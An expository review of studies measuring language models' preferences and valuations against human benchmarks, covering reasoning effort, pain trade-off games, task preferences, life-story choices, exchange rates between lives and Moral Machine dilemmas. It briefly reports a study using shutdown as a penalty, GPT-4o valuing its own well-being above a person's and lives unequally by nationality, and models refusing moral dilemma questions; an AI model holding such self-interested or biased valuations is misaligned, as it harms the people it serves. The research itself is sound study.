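The models kept working after they had solved the problem, which a worker trying to do as little as possible would not do. But the user had asked for high effort, and a conscientious employee told to be thorough would also check an easy job twice. The user pays for the tokens, and nothing in the experiment made them a cost to the model. Sun and colleagues suggest that users start at the lowest setting and move up only after a failed check. Their finding that higher settings sometimes fail where lower ones succeed is less certain than their cost results,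 because they ran each terminal task and repair only once per setting.

### Reasoning length and human response times

People take longer over harder problems, and reasoning models generate more tokens. An earlier study by de Varda and colleagues found that the length of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning predicted how long people took. The average correlation between reasoning length and human time was 0.57 across problems of the same kind and 0.97 across kinds of problem.

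Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, tested whether the match between models' reasoning length and people's response times depends on the effort setting. They gave OpenAI's open models GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B six sets of problems that people had already answered: arithmetic in digits, arithmetic in words, two kinds of formal logic, relations between objects, and intuitive judgments about causes. For each set, the researchers correlated the logarithm of the number of reasoning tokens with the logarithm of people's average response time.

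| | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average match within tasks | 0.570 | 0.567 | 0.562 |
| Correlation between tasks | 0.893 | 0.887 | 0.892 |

*The within-task averages are on a transformed scale, so they differ slightly from ordinary correlations.*

Within tasks, the correlations ranged from 0.24 to 0.91, so the match was close for some kinds of problem and weak for others. The correlation between tasks is high but is based on only six data points.

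The match hardly changed with the effort setting, but neither did the length of the reasoning, particularly in arithmetic, so there was little reason to expect the match to change. The statistical tests for a difference were also inconclusive. Hu and Wang infer that the setting is an upper limit on reasoning, and that training has already determined how much reasoning each problem gets. This may be true of the GPT-OSS models, but Sun and colleagues found that raising the setting on other models could make the same problem cost several times as much. Repeating the test on one of those models would show whether the match holds when effort changes substantially.

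*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found that GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning still tracked the time people took after controlling for question length. Length could otherwise have explained the match, because long questions take people longer to read and might also prompt longer answers. The correlation between question length and human response time was 0.67.

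Hu and Wang's arithmetic results also suggest that models write more when a problem is harder, not just because they are long-winded. In 47 of 48 comparisons between easier and harder sums, such as adding two numbers versus three, the models wrote more about the harder ones. Carrying a digit slowed people down when the sum was written in digits but had no clear effect when it was written in words, and the length of GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning followed the same pattern.

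Even a perfect match would not show that effort is a cost. Adding three numbers takes more steps than adding two for a person, a language model or a pocket calculator, but it does not follow that any of them would give something up to avoid the extra steps. The *n*-back experiments measure the cost of effort by how much money people turn down to avoid it. Response times don't measure any such sacrifice, and they aren't a reliable sign of dislike either, since people happily spend an hour on a crossword.

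*Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) points out that the match may also come from training, if models learned from examples in which harder problems had longer solutions. The study tried to avoid this problem by using content-moderation dilemmas, which have no correct answer, and deciding in advance which would be hard. Hu and Wang cite evidence that imitation is not enough to produce the match. Models trained to copy another model's written reasoning kept its style, but their average correlation with human response times was 0.34, down from 0.64. This evidence doesn't show whether models avoid effort, because a model could learn to use more tokens on hard problems without avoiding them.

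People sometimes give up on a hard problem because it isn't worth the trouble. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) therefore separates recognizing that a problem is difficult from deciding how long to think about it. As its title states, people disengage and reasoning models persist. A model could recognize difficulty much as people do and still lack their tendency to quit, and quitting is better evidence than slowness that effort is treated as a cost.

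### Trading points for pain

In 2024, Geoff Keeling, Winnie Street and colleagues at Google and the London School of Economics published an early test of whether models would give something up to avoid something described as unpleasant. In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, nine models played a game in which they chose 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. The researchers told the models that the goal was to get the most points, but that choosing 3 would cause a moment of pain. They varied the pain from 1 to 10 and asked 50 times at each level. Without the pain, every model chose 3 every time.

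Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+ mostly chose 3, the option that earned the most points, when the pain attached to it was mild, and switched to another option when it was severe. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each extra unit of pain cut the odds of choosing 3 by about 94%. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided even the mildest pain. In a second version, choosing 2 brought pleasure but earned fewer points. GPT-4o gave up points when the pleasure was strong enough, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept choosing the option with the most points.

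Like the *n*-back choice, the game sets a reward against something that varies in amount, in this case pain instead of effort. But the *n*-back participants did the work, while the models only read about pain. Keeling and colleagues suggest that safety training may explain why some models avoided all pain, and they caution against treating the game as a test of whether models can feel. Some models also misread the scale. When the researchers described the pain in words instead of numbers, Command R+ avoided "extremely intense" pain but went back to choosing 3 when the pain was "excruciating".

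A follow-up, *Beyond Mimicry* (2025), replaced pain and pleasure with other penalties and rewards. In one version, a model that took the maximum number of points would be shut down. Shutdown is a more relevant penalty for an AI system, but it was still only described to the model. The models tested are now old, and later studies use tasks that the model has to carry out.

### Easy, hard and tedious tasks

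In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang and colleagues let twenty models choose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, then do the one they chose. The longer version always had twice as many items, and for most tasks the choices ranged from 5 versus 10 items to 80 versus 160. Three tasks were tedious: converting temperatures, converting numbers to Roman numerals and putting words in alphabetical order. The other three were creative, such as writing crossword clues or metaphors.

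Models usually chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks than for other tasks with the same output length. This gap was larger in more capable models. Its correlation with a general capability score was 0.83 among the nine models that always reasoned and 0.58 among the nine that did not reason, though the latter could be due to chance.

Wang and colleagues argue that saving tokens can't explain the pattern, because the more capable reasoning models chose more of the longer creative tasks. Boredom is one possible explanation, at least in the sense of a tendency to avoid repetitive work. Another is that models avoid tasks where they could make mistakes. All three tedious tasks have right answers and none of the creative ones do, so a model listing 160 temperatures has 160 chances to be wrong. Testing a tedious task with no right answer, or an interesting one with a checkable answer,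 would help separate the two explanations.

The experiment also offered no reward for the longer list, so it doesn't show how much reward the models would need to do the extra work. Researchers could measure this by giving points for each option and raising the points for the longer list until the model switches to it. People could do the same tasks for money. Wang and colleagues did not test people, so it is unknown whether the models' dislike of tedious work is stronger or weaker than a person's.

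Preferences about difficulty have varied between models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) found that Claude Opus 4 weakly preferred easier tasks. *Task Preferences*, a summary of the company's later tests on 3,600 tasks, reports that Claude Mythos Preview showed the highest correlation between preference and difficulty of any model tested, and that it favored complex tasks it could explore on its own. Anthropic also reports that Claude Mythos 5 preferred more creative and narrative tasks than Claude Opus 4.8 did.

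Some people choose the harder *n*-back, so a liking for hard problems would not set a model apart from people. But a change of this size between versions suggests that any aversion to effort depends on how a company trains a particular model, rather than on the way all language models produce text.

### Do models work harder for outcomes they prefer?

People usually work harder for causes they care about. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman tested whether seven recent models do the same. They first had each model choose between two outcomes at a time, such as saving the lives of people from different countries or adopting different policies, and ranked the outcomes by how much the model favored them.

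Next, the models wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. The prompt described each task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Each model did the same task twice, once for an outcome near the top of its own ranking and once for one near the bottom. Three other models judged which piece was better without being shown the outcomes. The researchers then changed the prompt in other ways for comparison.

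| Entry with this prompt | Compared with | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model prefers | Outcome it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Instruction to make a maximum effort | No such instruction | 76.8% |
| "You are world-class" | "You are skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

*A share of 50% means no difference. Ties are left out.*

A preferred outcome made almost no difference, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. When told to try harder, the models wrote better and the judges could tell, so the result can't be explained by models being unable to improve or judges being unable to notice. The models also took the outcome into account in at least some cases, since they wrote worse entries when winning would fund something harmful.

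Models did better when told to try harder, which also shows that they do not always give their best work, contrary to what Belotti and colleagues conclude. The two sets of results may still be compatible, because models may already do about as well as they can on questions with right answers, while an essay can nearly always be longer or better argued. Zhou and Ackerman saw no improvement when they tried a similar instruction on standard tests in mathematics, science and coding.

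If models cared about the outcomes and preferred to avoid effort, they should have worked harder for better outcomes. They didn't, but this does not show which assumption was wrong. The models may not care about the outcomes outside the choice test, may not believe that an essay will save lives, or may be unable to turn a preference into better writing without being told to. Zhou and Ackerman did not test people, whose essays might not improve much either if the prize went to a stranger's cause. An earlier 2026 study by Slama and colleagues found that models' preferences predicted which donations they recommended and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on the quality of their work.

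*Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) reaches a much more positive conclusion. The researchers asked five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do a wide range of tasks. The ratings were consistent when the researchers asked again, with an average correlation of 0.88 between the first and second answers. Coding tasks scored high, while repetitive tasks, such as counting to a billion, scored low.

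The ratings also predicted behavior. In separate conversations, models tended to choose the task they had rated higher, by 12 points on average. Their ratings before starting correlated at 0.33 with the quality of the work, as judged by another model, and at 0.18 with its length. Telling a model that the task was futile or meaningless made its work shorter and worse. Promising a reward had mixed effects, but threatening a loss of money reliably made answers longer.

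These findings are evidence that what models say about their motivation is connected to what they do. But most of them come from comparing different tasks, while Zhou and Ackerman kept the task the same and changed only the outcome. A model will do badly at counting to a billion however motivated it is, so a low motivation score may only be a prediction of poor performance. The futility prompt said "there is no point in trying hard", which makes its effect less surprising. In both studies, then, models respond to being told how hard to try. The effect of threatened losses is harder to explain this way and is worth testing on newer models.

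The evidence about choices also has a gap, because no model in Nahum and colleagues' experiment carried out the task it chose. The researchers write in their results section that models had to do the chosen task, but they write in their methods section that they stopped each response after the choice. The models may still have expected to do the work.

Nahum and colleagues also surveyed 162 people about 60 of the tasks. Some rated how motivated a typical person would be to do each task, and others rated a typical AI system. The models' own ratings had a moderate correlation of 0.47 with the ratings for people, and 0.39 with those for AI systems. The ratings for people measure what people expect of one another, not what they would do or how much they would want to be paid. Respondents expected people to be keen to volunteer at an animal shelter and AI systems not to be. The models reported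 high motivation for this task, although they cannot physically do it. Their score is therefore more likely to reflect how people write about volunteering than an estimate of the work involved.

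## Trade-offs between income, long life and moral concerns

Most jobs bundle pay with stress, risk and time away from family, so it is hard to tell how much income people would give up for a longer or easier life. Dangerous jobs pay more, for example, but they also differ from safe ones in other ways, and the people who take them may mind danger less than most. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could help measure these trade-offs. They showed OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and about 2,900 Americans the same pairs of life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. Most studies of models' valuations lack such a large matched human sample.

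### Choosing between two lives

Each story describes a fictional person's work, family, friends, hobbies and death in three to five paragraphs. A published sample is about a folk musician from Tennessee who tours with her brothers, collects cowboy boots, never marries and dies of meningitis. The researchers used 28 basic stories and varied five details at random.

| Detail | How it varied |
|---|---|
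| Age at death | 60 to 90 |
| Yearly household income | Two-thirds to four-thirds of a typical figure for the occupation |
| Year of death | 2000 to 2019, which also determined the year of birth |
| Hardship at work | In a quarter of the pairs, one story mentioned it |
| Good health before the final illness | In a quarter of the pairs, one story mentioned it |

Because these details were random, a preference for longer lives cannot come from the longer-lived characters also having happier marriages.

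The human participants took an online survey in March and April 2025. Each chose between the two stories in six pairs, and most returned about four weeks later for six more pairs, including one they had already seen. The researchers excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on a pair or failed checks for AI-written answers, which left 29,748 choices. They weighted the remaining participants to match American adults in age, gender, race, education and income.

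The researchers gave GPT-5.4 each pair in a separate conversation, with a persona prompt that described it as an adult American. It answered directly in one run and with reasoning in another. The researchers collected its choices before they published any of the human results, so it could not have learned those results in training. It could still have learned from older research on what people will pay for safety.

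### Predicting which life people prefer

| Whose choices | Correlation | Same choice |
|---|---|---|
| Two different people | 0.22 | 61% |
| GPT-5.4 (direct answers) and a person | 0.33 | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 (reasoned answers) and a person | 0.36 | 68% |
| The same person, asked twice | 0.49 | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 (direct answers), asked twice | 0.83 | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 (reasoned answers), asked twice | 0.88 | 94% |

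*The correlation is roughly the share of choices that match minus the share that do not.*

GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. A model can do this just by picking what most people prefer. If 80% of people prefer life A and 20% prefer life B, two random people will agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, but a model that always picks A will agree with a random person 80% of the time.

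To find out how often GPT-5.4 was right about this, Abdel Haq and colleagues separated its accuracy from noise in people's answers and from real disagreement among people.

They measured noise with the repeated pairs. Suppose each answer reflects a person's real preference with probability 1 − *ν* and is otherwise a coin flip. Two answers from the same person are then related only if neither is a coin flip, so

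(1 − *ν*)² = 0.489

which gives *ν* = 0.30. People therefore answered as if they were choosing at random 30% of the time. The same calculation gives 9% for GPT-5.4's direct answers and 6% for its reasoned answers.

The correlation was 0.217 between two people's answers and 0.489 between the answers of one person asked twice. If everyone had the same preferences, these would be equal. Dividing the first by the second removes the noise and gives a correlation of 0.44 between two people's real preferences. The researchers assumed that the split of opinion varies across pairs of lives according to a beta distribution, a standard curve for proportions. On that assumption, an average of 80% of people really prefer the same life in a pair.

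A model that always knew the majority's preference, but was as noisy as GPT-5.4's direct answers, would have this correlation with people:

0.70 × 0.91 × 0.59 = 0.38

Here 0.70 and 0.91 are the shares of human and model answers that are not random, and 0.59 is the average gap between the majority and minority shares. The actual correlation was 0.33, which is 86% of the maximum when calculated from unrounded values. For reasoned answers, the correlation was 92% of the maximum.

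Abdel Haq and colleagues interpret these percentages as how often the model correctly infers what the majority prefers. Their formula treats a failed inference as a random guess, which is right half the time, so GPT-5.4's underlying preference would match the majority's in about 93% of pairs for direct answers and 96% for reasoned ones. These estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval around the 86% figure for direct answers extends down to about 63% and includes 100%.

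By the same arithmetic, a model with no noise that always followed the majority would have a correlation of about 0.41 with people's answers. Knowing each person's own preference would raise that to 0.70. GPT-5.4 is close to the 0.41 limit.

Giving GPT-5.4 personal details about each respondent did not help to close that gap. The researchers told the model each person's age, gender, marital status and number of children. In another run, they added the person's answers to eight questions about attitudes, such as how much they valued a long life and how willing they were to take risks. With all of this information, the correlation with people's choices rose from 0.33 to 0.36 for direct answers and fell from 0.36 to 0.33 for reasoned answers. The model used the details, since many of its choices changed, but its choices did not get closer to what the person had chosen. An assistant might likewise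 adjust its advice after reading a user's profile without making the advice more suitable.

### What a longer life is worth

The researchers next estimated how much each detail affected the choice. Dividing the effect of a longer life by the effect of a higher income shows how much income a longer life is worth, in the same way that willingness to pay is calculated for a product feature. This ratio does not depend on how random the answers are.

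| | People | GPT-5.4, direct answers | GPT-5.4, reasoned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of income | 1 | 1.27 | 0.89 |
| Effect of a longer life | 1 | 1.84 | 2.02 |
| Effect of hardship at work | 1 | 0.87 | 1.56 |
| Valuation of a longer life | 1 | 1.44 | 2.26 |
| Valuation of avoiding hardship | 1 | 0.68 | 1.75 |

*All figures are relative to people's. The valuations are the effects divided by the effect of income.*

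For example, if people would give up $2,000 of yearly income to live one year longer, the direct answers would imply giving up about $2,900 and the reasoned answers about $4,500. People's responses to good health and year of birth were too imprecise for a useful comparison.

Abdel Haq and colleagues conclude that the model's direct answers quantitatively replicate human preferences, because its valuations of a longer life and of hardship did not differ significantly from people's. But both differences were close to significant. The 95% confidence interval for a longer life runs from 2% below the human valuation to 91% above it, so the model might value a longer life almost twice as much as people do. The interval for hardship runs from 66% below to 3% above. For reasoned answers, the difference in the value of a longer life was statistically significant.

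Reasoning made GPT-5.4 slightly better at predicting choices but worse at estimating valuations. The researchers suggest that reasoning helps the model focus on a story's most striking features, while trading income against years of life depends more on intuition. The valuation of longevity changed mostly because reasoning reduced the weight on income by 30%; it raised the weight on a longer life by only 10%.

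Results for other OpenAI models also suggest that predicting choices and estimating valuations are separate skills.

| Model | Correlation with people's choices | Valuation of a longer life | Valuation of avoiding hardship |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.28 | −5% | +20% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.26 | −72% | +34% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.33 | −31% | −31% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.27 | −51% | −45% |
| o4-mini, reasoned answers | 0.30 | +21% | +65% |
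| o3, reasoned answers | 0.36 | +42% | +76% |
| GPT-5.4, direct answers | 0.33 | +44% | −32% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoned answers | 0.36 | +126% | +75% |

*Valuations are shown as differences from people's.*

GPT-4o, one of the oldest models in the table, came closest to people on both valuations but was among the worst at predicting choices. Without the human survey, a researcher could not have known which model's valuations to trust.

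GPT-5.4 did better at valuing whole stories. After accounting for the five random details, the researchers estimated how much the rest of each story was worth in income. A value of 0.5 means that the story's advantage over the average story was worth a 65% rise in income. Across the 28 stories, people's valuations accounted for 84% of the variation in the model's valuations when these came from direct answers, and a one-point difference between stories in people's valuations corresponded to a one-point difference in the model's. With reasoned answers, people's valuations accounted for 58% of the variation, and a one-point difference in them corresponded to a 1.28-point difference in the model's.

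The order of the stories also affected choices. When GPT-5.4 answered directly, it favored the story in the opposite position from the one people favored, about five times as strongly, but when it reasoned first, it favored the same position as people, 1.7 times as strongly. The researchers adjusted for order, so it should not distort the average valuations, but it could change an individual choice. In a preliminary test with GPT-4o, swapping the stories moved the model's stated probabilities by about 11 percentage points when it was at least 80% sure of its choice and by 28 points when it was less than 60% sure.

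### Exchange rates between lives

The life stories were about what people would want for themselves. When choosing which strangers to save, many people would refuse to value one stranger's life above another's. In *Utility Engineering*, researchers at the Center for AI Safety and two American universities estimated how much language models value some people's lives relative to others'.

They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak and a 10% fall in global poverty, and asked which the model preferred. It had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers asked most questions ten times and showed each pair in both orders. They then gave every outcome a utility that varies from one answer to the next, following a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. The probability that a model prefers *x* to *y* is

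P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²))

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. If the means are 1.0 and 0.5 and both standard deviations are 0.5, the model prefers *x* about 76% of the time. These utilities predicted the choices of larger models better, and the largest models contradicted themselves in a circle less than 1% of the time.

To compare lives, the researchers used outcomes such as a certain number of people from one country surviving a terminal illness. For each country, they fitted a curve to the utility of saving *N* people:

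*U*(*N*) = *a* × ln(*N*) + *b*

Suppose *a* is 1 for both Japan and the United States, while *b* is 2.3 for Japan and 0 for the United States. Saving one Japanese person then has a utility of 2.3. Saving ten Americans has about the same utility, because ln(10) is about 2.3, so the exchange rate is ten Americans to one Japanese person.

The logarithm makes exchange rates very sensitive to *a* and to the gap in *b*. If the gap in *b* were 1.15, the rate would be about three to one. If *a* were also halved, the rate would return to ten to one. A model whose choices depend little on the number of people saved can produce an extreme rate from a modest preference between nationalities, much as indifference to price produces an enormous willingness to pay for a hotel room.

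GPT-4o's choices implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American lives, and one atheist's life about ten Christian lives. The model also appeared to value its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Arctotherium's *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated* puts the implied value of one Nigerian life at roughly 20 American lives. In the waiting-room experiment, by contrast, most models put the lowest price on an hour in Africa.

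The same method could put a price on a life by comparing it with sums of money. The experiment included dollar amounts to help place the other outcomes on the scale, but the study's first author later said that nearly all of these amounts ranked below saving lives. The exchange rates therefore do not give a meaningful dollar value for a life.

These results also have no human comparison. The researchers compared models' political preferences with those of politicians simulated by another model. In a separate experiment, they trained a small model to follow the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. Real people might not value all nationalities equally either, and the study cannot show whether GPT-4o's preferences were stronger than theirs.

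### Do the exchange rates survive rewording?

*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4o was asked whether to save a person from one country or a person from another, for every pairing of 11 countries. GPT-4o favored some countries over others when it had to choose, but when it was given a "no preference" option, it chose that every time. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports a similar result across 24 models. When they could answer "equal" or "depends" to questions about their preferences, they did so between 48% and 100% of the time.

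*Utility Engineering* already partly accounts for indifference by averaging each model's choices over both orders of the options. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to pick "A" whatever the order, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to pick "B". Averaging turns these choices into a 50–50 split, and the researchers found that it made the utilities fit better.

GPT-4o treats two lives as equal when given a neutral option, but this does not fully explain an exchange rate of ten Americans to one Japanese person. If nationality only broke ties, GPT-4o would still save two Americans over one Japanese person, whereas the exchange rate implies the opposite choice. However, the rate is estimated from fitted curves, so it does not prove that GPT-4o would actually save one Japanese person over nine Americans.

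Another critic reran the experiment with the study's published code and thought GPT-4o might be misreading the question. The question was which outcome the model preferred, with no mention that choosing one group meant the other would die. A model might treat the options as two pieces of news and choose the more welcome one. The critic added a sentence to each option specifying who would die.

| | Original wording | With the deaths stated |
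|---|---|---|
| American lives equal to one Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| American lives equal to one Nigerian life | 12 | 2 |
| Christian lives equal to one atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |
| Atheist lives equal to one Muslim life | 1.6 | 1.3 |

*GPT-4o's exchange rates in the critic's rerun.*

GPT-4o ranked the groups in the same order under both wordings, but most of the gaps were much smaller under the new one. Even with the original wording, GPT-4o's answers in the rerun implied that one Japanese life was worth 6.2 American lives, compared with about ten in the study.

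The study's first author replied that the prompt was meant to compare states of the world, and that stating the deaths changes those states. He also said that adding "who would otherwise die" to the original options had barely changed the size of the gaps. The critic answered that the paper still presents the results as the value of the lives themselves, which is how most readers would understand them.

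The critic and the author also disagreed about how GPT-4o mini chooses between $30 and saving one person. The critic found that the model chose the money 68% of the time with the options in one order, but almost always saved the person when the order was reversed. The author tried the same prompt and found a probability above 95% that the model would save the person.

The author conceded that the models have no single set of utilities and said that the exchange rates move much closer to one when the models reason first. This weakens the claim that the rates reveal deeply held values. It also makes them a poor guide to what an assistant would decide if it had time to reason and knew who would die.

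*Utility Engineering* reports that GPT-4o's utilities stayed highly correlated across seven languages and several changes of wording and punctuation. This is evidence that the ranking is stable, but weaker evidence that the exchange rates are, because a small change in utility can cause a large change in the rate. The rewordings changed phrases such as "which option do you prefer" but did not change what would happen to the people in the other option.

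It is also unclear whether such preferences affect what models do. The researchers found that the largest models named their highest-utility option in more than 60% of open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, but this choice was still hypothetical. In the essay-writing experiment in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, models worked no harder for the outcomes they preferred. Weak stated preferences are unlikely to explain this, because the preferred outcomes had much higher fitted utility than the ones the models ranked low.

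### Moral judgments with human data

The *Moral Machine*, an online experiment published in 2018, provides a human benchmark for choices between lives. People from 233 countries and territories made 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the victims' age, sex, social status and number, and whether they were crossing the road legally.

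Researchers summarize the answers by the effect of each factor, which *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025) describes as the difference between the probabilities of sparing two kinds of character. If the young are spared 70% of the time and the elderly 30%, the effect of age is 0.4. The sign shows which group is favored, and the size shows how strongly. A model's preference can have the same sign as people's but be much stronger or weaker.

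*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) compared 75 versions of language models with this benchmark. Each answered 5,000 or 10,000 dilemmas. Takemoto calculated each model's overall distance from people as the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the model's effect and the human effect for each of the nine factors.

Larger models were generally closer to people. The distance *D* shrank with the number of parameters *S* according to

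*D* ∝ *S*^−0.10

so a model ten times as large was about 21% closer. At this rate, halving the distance would take a model about a thousand times as large. Size accounted for half of the variation between models. Models that reasoned first were also closer, especially small ones. By Takemoto's estimates, reasoning reduced the distance by about 30% for a model with one billion parameters but only 9% for one with 100 billion.

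The distance combines errors of direction and strength, as these invented figures for a single factor show.

| Effect for people | Effect for the model | Distance | Type of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | Same direction, too strong |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | Same direction, too weak |
| 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.4 | Opposite direction |

A shrinking distance could therefore mean that larger models reverse fewer human judgments, or only that they hold the same judgments with a strength closer to people's. The second would matter less to someone worried about a car sparing the wrong person. A model closer to people is not necessarily more moral. For example, if participants favored people of higher status, a model that ignored status would be further from them. The participants were also mostly from Western countries, so their average does not represent the world.

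Other studies of moral dilemmas have run into more basic problems. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) found that models often refused to answer Moral Machine questions at first. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025), which covers dilemmas about maximizing overall welfare, discarded results for 5 of 30 models because their answers were too inconsistent. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) used a matched human sample of only 31 people. Some of its questions added a compromise and a new way of seeing the problem to the two original choices. The study took the most popular answer as the human preference, so a narrow majority counted the same as a unanimous vote.

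Even a precise average can be misleading when people disagree. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) fits several rankings to the Moral Machine data instead of one. The most common ranking, which favors protecting vulnerable people, accounted for 59% of the human comparisons, and another, which favors people of high status, accounted for 26%. Gemma 4 31B's choices came closer to following a single ranking than those of any other model in the study.

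Suppose 65% of people would always spare the person of lower status and 35% would always spare the person of higher status. The average effect of lower status would then be 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30. A model that spared the lower-status person in a random 65% of cases would match this average, though none of these people choose at random. A model that always spared the lower-status person would have an effect of 1, far from the human average, even though it made the same choices as most people.

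## Why model and human valuations are hard to compare

In the patience experiments, GPT-4 looked patient or impatient depending on which people it was compared with. Measured gaps between models and people often depend on choices like this, and researchers can avoid, or at least check for, most of the problems these choices cause.

### Which people?

A published human benchmark is free to use, but it usually comes from another year, country or kind of survey. Correcting it for inflation doesn't account for changes in how people live. A driver stuck in traffic in 2001 had no smartphone, and may have valued ten minutes differently from the same driver today.

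The same experiment can give quite different figures for different groups of people. Kong, Jin and Zhang (2026), in *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation*, compared GPT-4o with people in a purchasing game where a long wait can be a sign of a good product. The original study estimated the effect of this signal at 0.85 on its statistical scale. When other researchers repeated the experiment, they got 0.22 in South Carolina and 0.69 in Michigan. All three count as the same finding because the effect has the same sign and is statistically significant. GPT-4o also met that standard under the paper's best prompt, but its estimate was 1.60, almost twice the largest human figure. A replication can therefore count as successful without matching the size of the effect, which is a serious limitation when the aim is to put a price on something.

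A matched human sample removes the differences in date, country and method, but the people in it may still not do what they say. People tend to overstate what they would pay, which economists call *hypothetical bias*. Suppose shoppers say they would pay $4 for a toothpaste but stop buying it above $3. Compared with the survey, a model that answers $4 would look more accurate than one that answers $3, even though $3 better predicts what shoppers will pay.

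Researchers usually deal with hypothetical choices by making some of them real, as Chen and colleagues did by paying one participant in thirty. They can't do the same for a model, and promised pay made no difference in the real-effort study. They can still decide whether to compare the model with what people say they would do or with what people actually do.

A newer problem is that some people who take online surveys for money let a chatbot answer for them. Suppose people accept an offer 50% of the time, a model accepts it 90% of the time, and a fifth of the respondents secretly use that model. The survey will report

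0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58%

so the gap shrinks from 40 points to 32 and the model looks more human than it is. Researchers can screen respondents, as Abdel Haq and colleagues did, or test people in person. Surveys from before ChatGPT don't have this problem, which is one argument for old benchmarks.

### A thousand runs are not a thousand people

A thousand runs of one prompt are draws from a single set of probabilities, unlike the answers of a thousand people, which reflect different tastes. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) proves that, if the sampling is unbiased, the average of many such choices approaches the average of the probabilities the model assigned to the options when it chose. For a one-word answer, a researcher with access to the probabilities can read them from a single run. In the paper's pricing experiment, using the probabilities instead of the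 sampled choices gave sufficiently accurate estimates with as little as a twentieth of the computation.

Recorded choices can also mislead when the sampling temperature is zero. In Sun and Zhang's example, a brand of diapers cuts its price. If the model's probability of choosing it rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the recorded choice changes and the model looks very sensitive to price. If the probability rises from 0.01 to 0.49, the recorded choice stays the same and the model looks insensitive to price.

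Running a prompt more times gives a more precise estimate of the model's answer to that prompt, but doesn't show how the answer would change with different wording. Suppose a researcher writes five reasonable versions of a question about paying a $6 toll to save twenty minutes, and runs each one 1,000 times. The effect of wording would show up only in the differences between the five versions, however many times each was run.

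| Wording | Accepts the toll | Standard error across runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 1.4 points |
| 2 | 55% | 1.6 points |
| 3 | 81% | 1.2 points |
| 4 | 40% | 1.5 points |
| 5 | 62% | 1.5 points |

*Invented figures.*

The average is 62%. Treating the 5,000 answers as independent respondents gives a standard error of 0.7 points and a 95% confidence interval of about 61% to 63%. But the results for the five wordings have a standard deviation of 15.8 points. Treating each wording as one observation gives a standard error of 15.8 / √5 = 7.1 points and, with only five observations, a 95% confidence interval of about 42% to 82%.

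With *W* wordings and *R* runs of each, the uncertainty in the average is roughly

variance = *s*² / *W* + *p*(1 − *p*) / (*W* × *R*)

where *s* is the standard deviation between wordings and *p* is the average acceptance rate. Extra runs shrink only the second term, which is already tiny here. If 60% of people accepted the toll, the first analysis would report a significant difference between people and the model, while the second would find none.

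### How formatting changes the price of an hour

The spread in that example is invented, but real models can be just as sensitive. The latest version of *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (Mohammadi, 2024) tests four recent open models. Its first example is a choice between a $200 flight that takes five hours and a $350 flight that takes two. Adding five blank lines after the question lowered Gemma 4 12B's probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 0.915 to 0.593. Adding four invisible characters raised Muse Glimmer's from 0.438 to 0.531. Repeating the original prompt would not have revealed either effect, because the probabilities stay the same unless the text changes.

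Changing one detail at a time is a useful check, but the details interact. Raising the price of the cheaper flight by $150 lowered Muse Glimmer's *log-odds* of choosing it, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), by 3.25. After ten small changes to the wording and layout, the same price rise lowered them by only 2.50. To divide the credit, Mohammadi uses the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for sharing out a result that several contributors produced together. It makes the changes in every possible order and averages what each one adds when its turn comes:

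*φ*ᵢ = average over all orders of [*v*(*S* and *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

Here *S* is the set of changes already made, and *v* is their combined effect on the log-odds. If we treat the ten edits as one change and the price rise as another, they can be made in only two orders. The Shapley value of the price rise is the average of its effects in those two orders, −3.25 and −2.50, or about −2.88.

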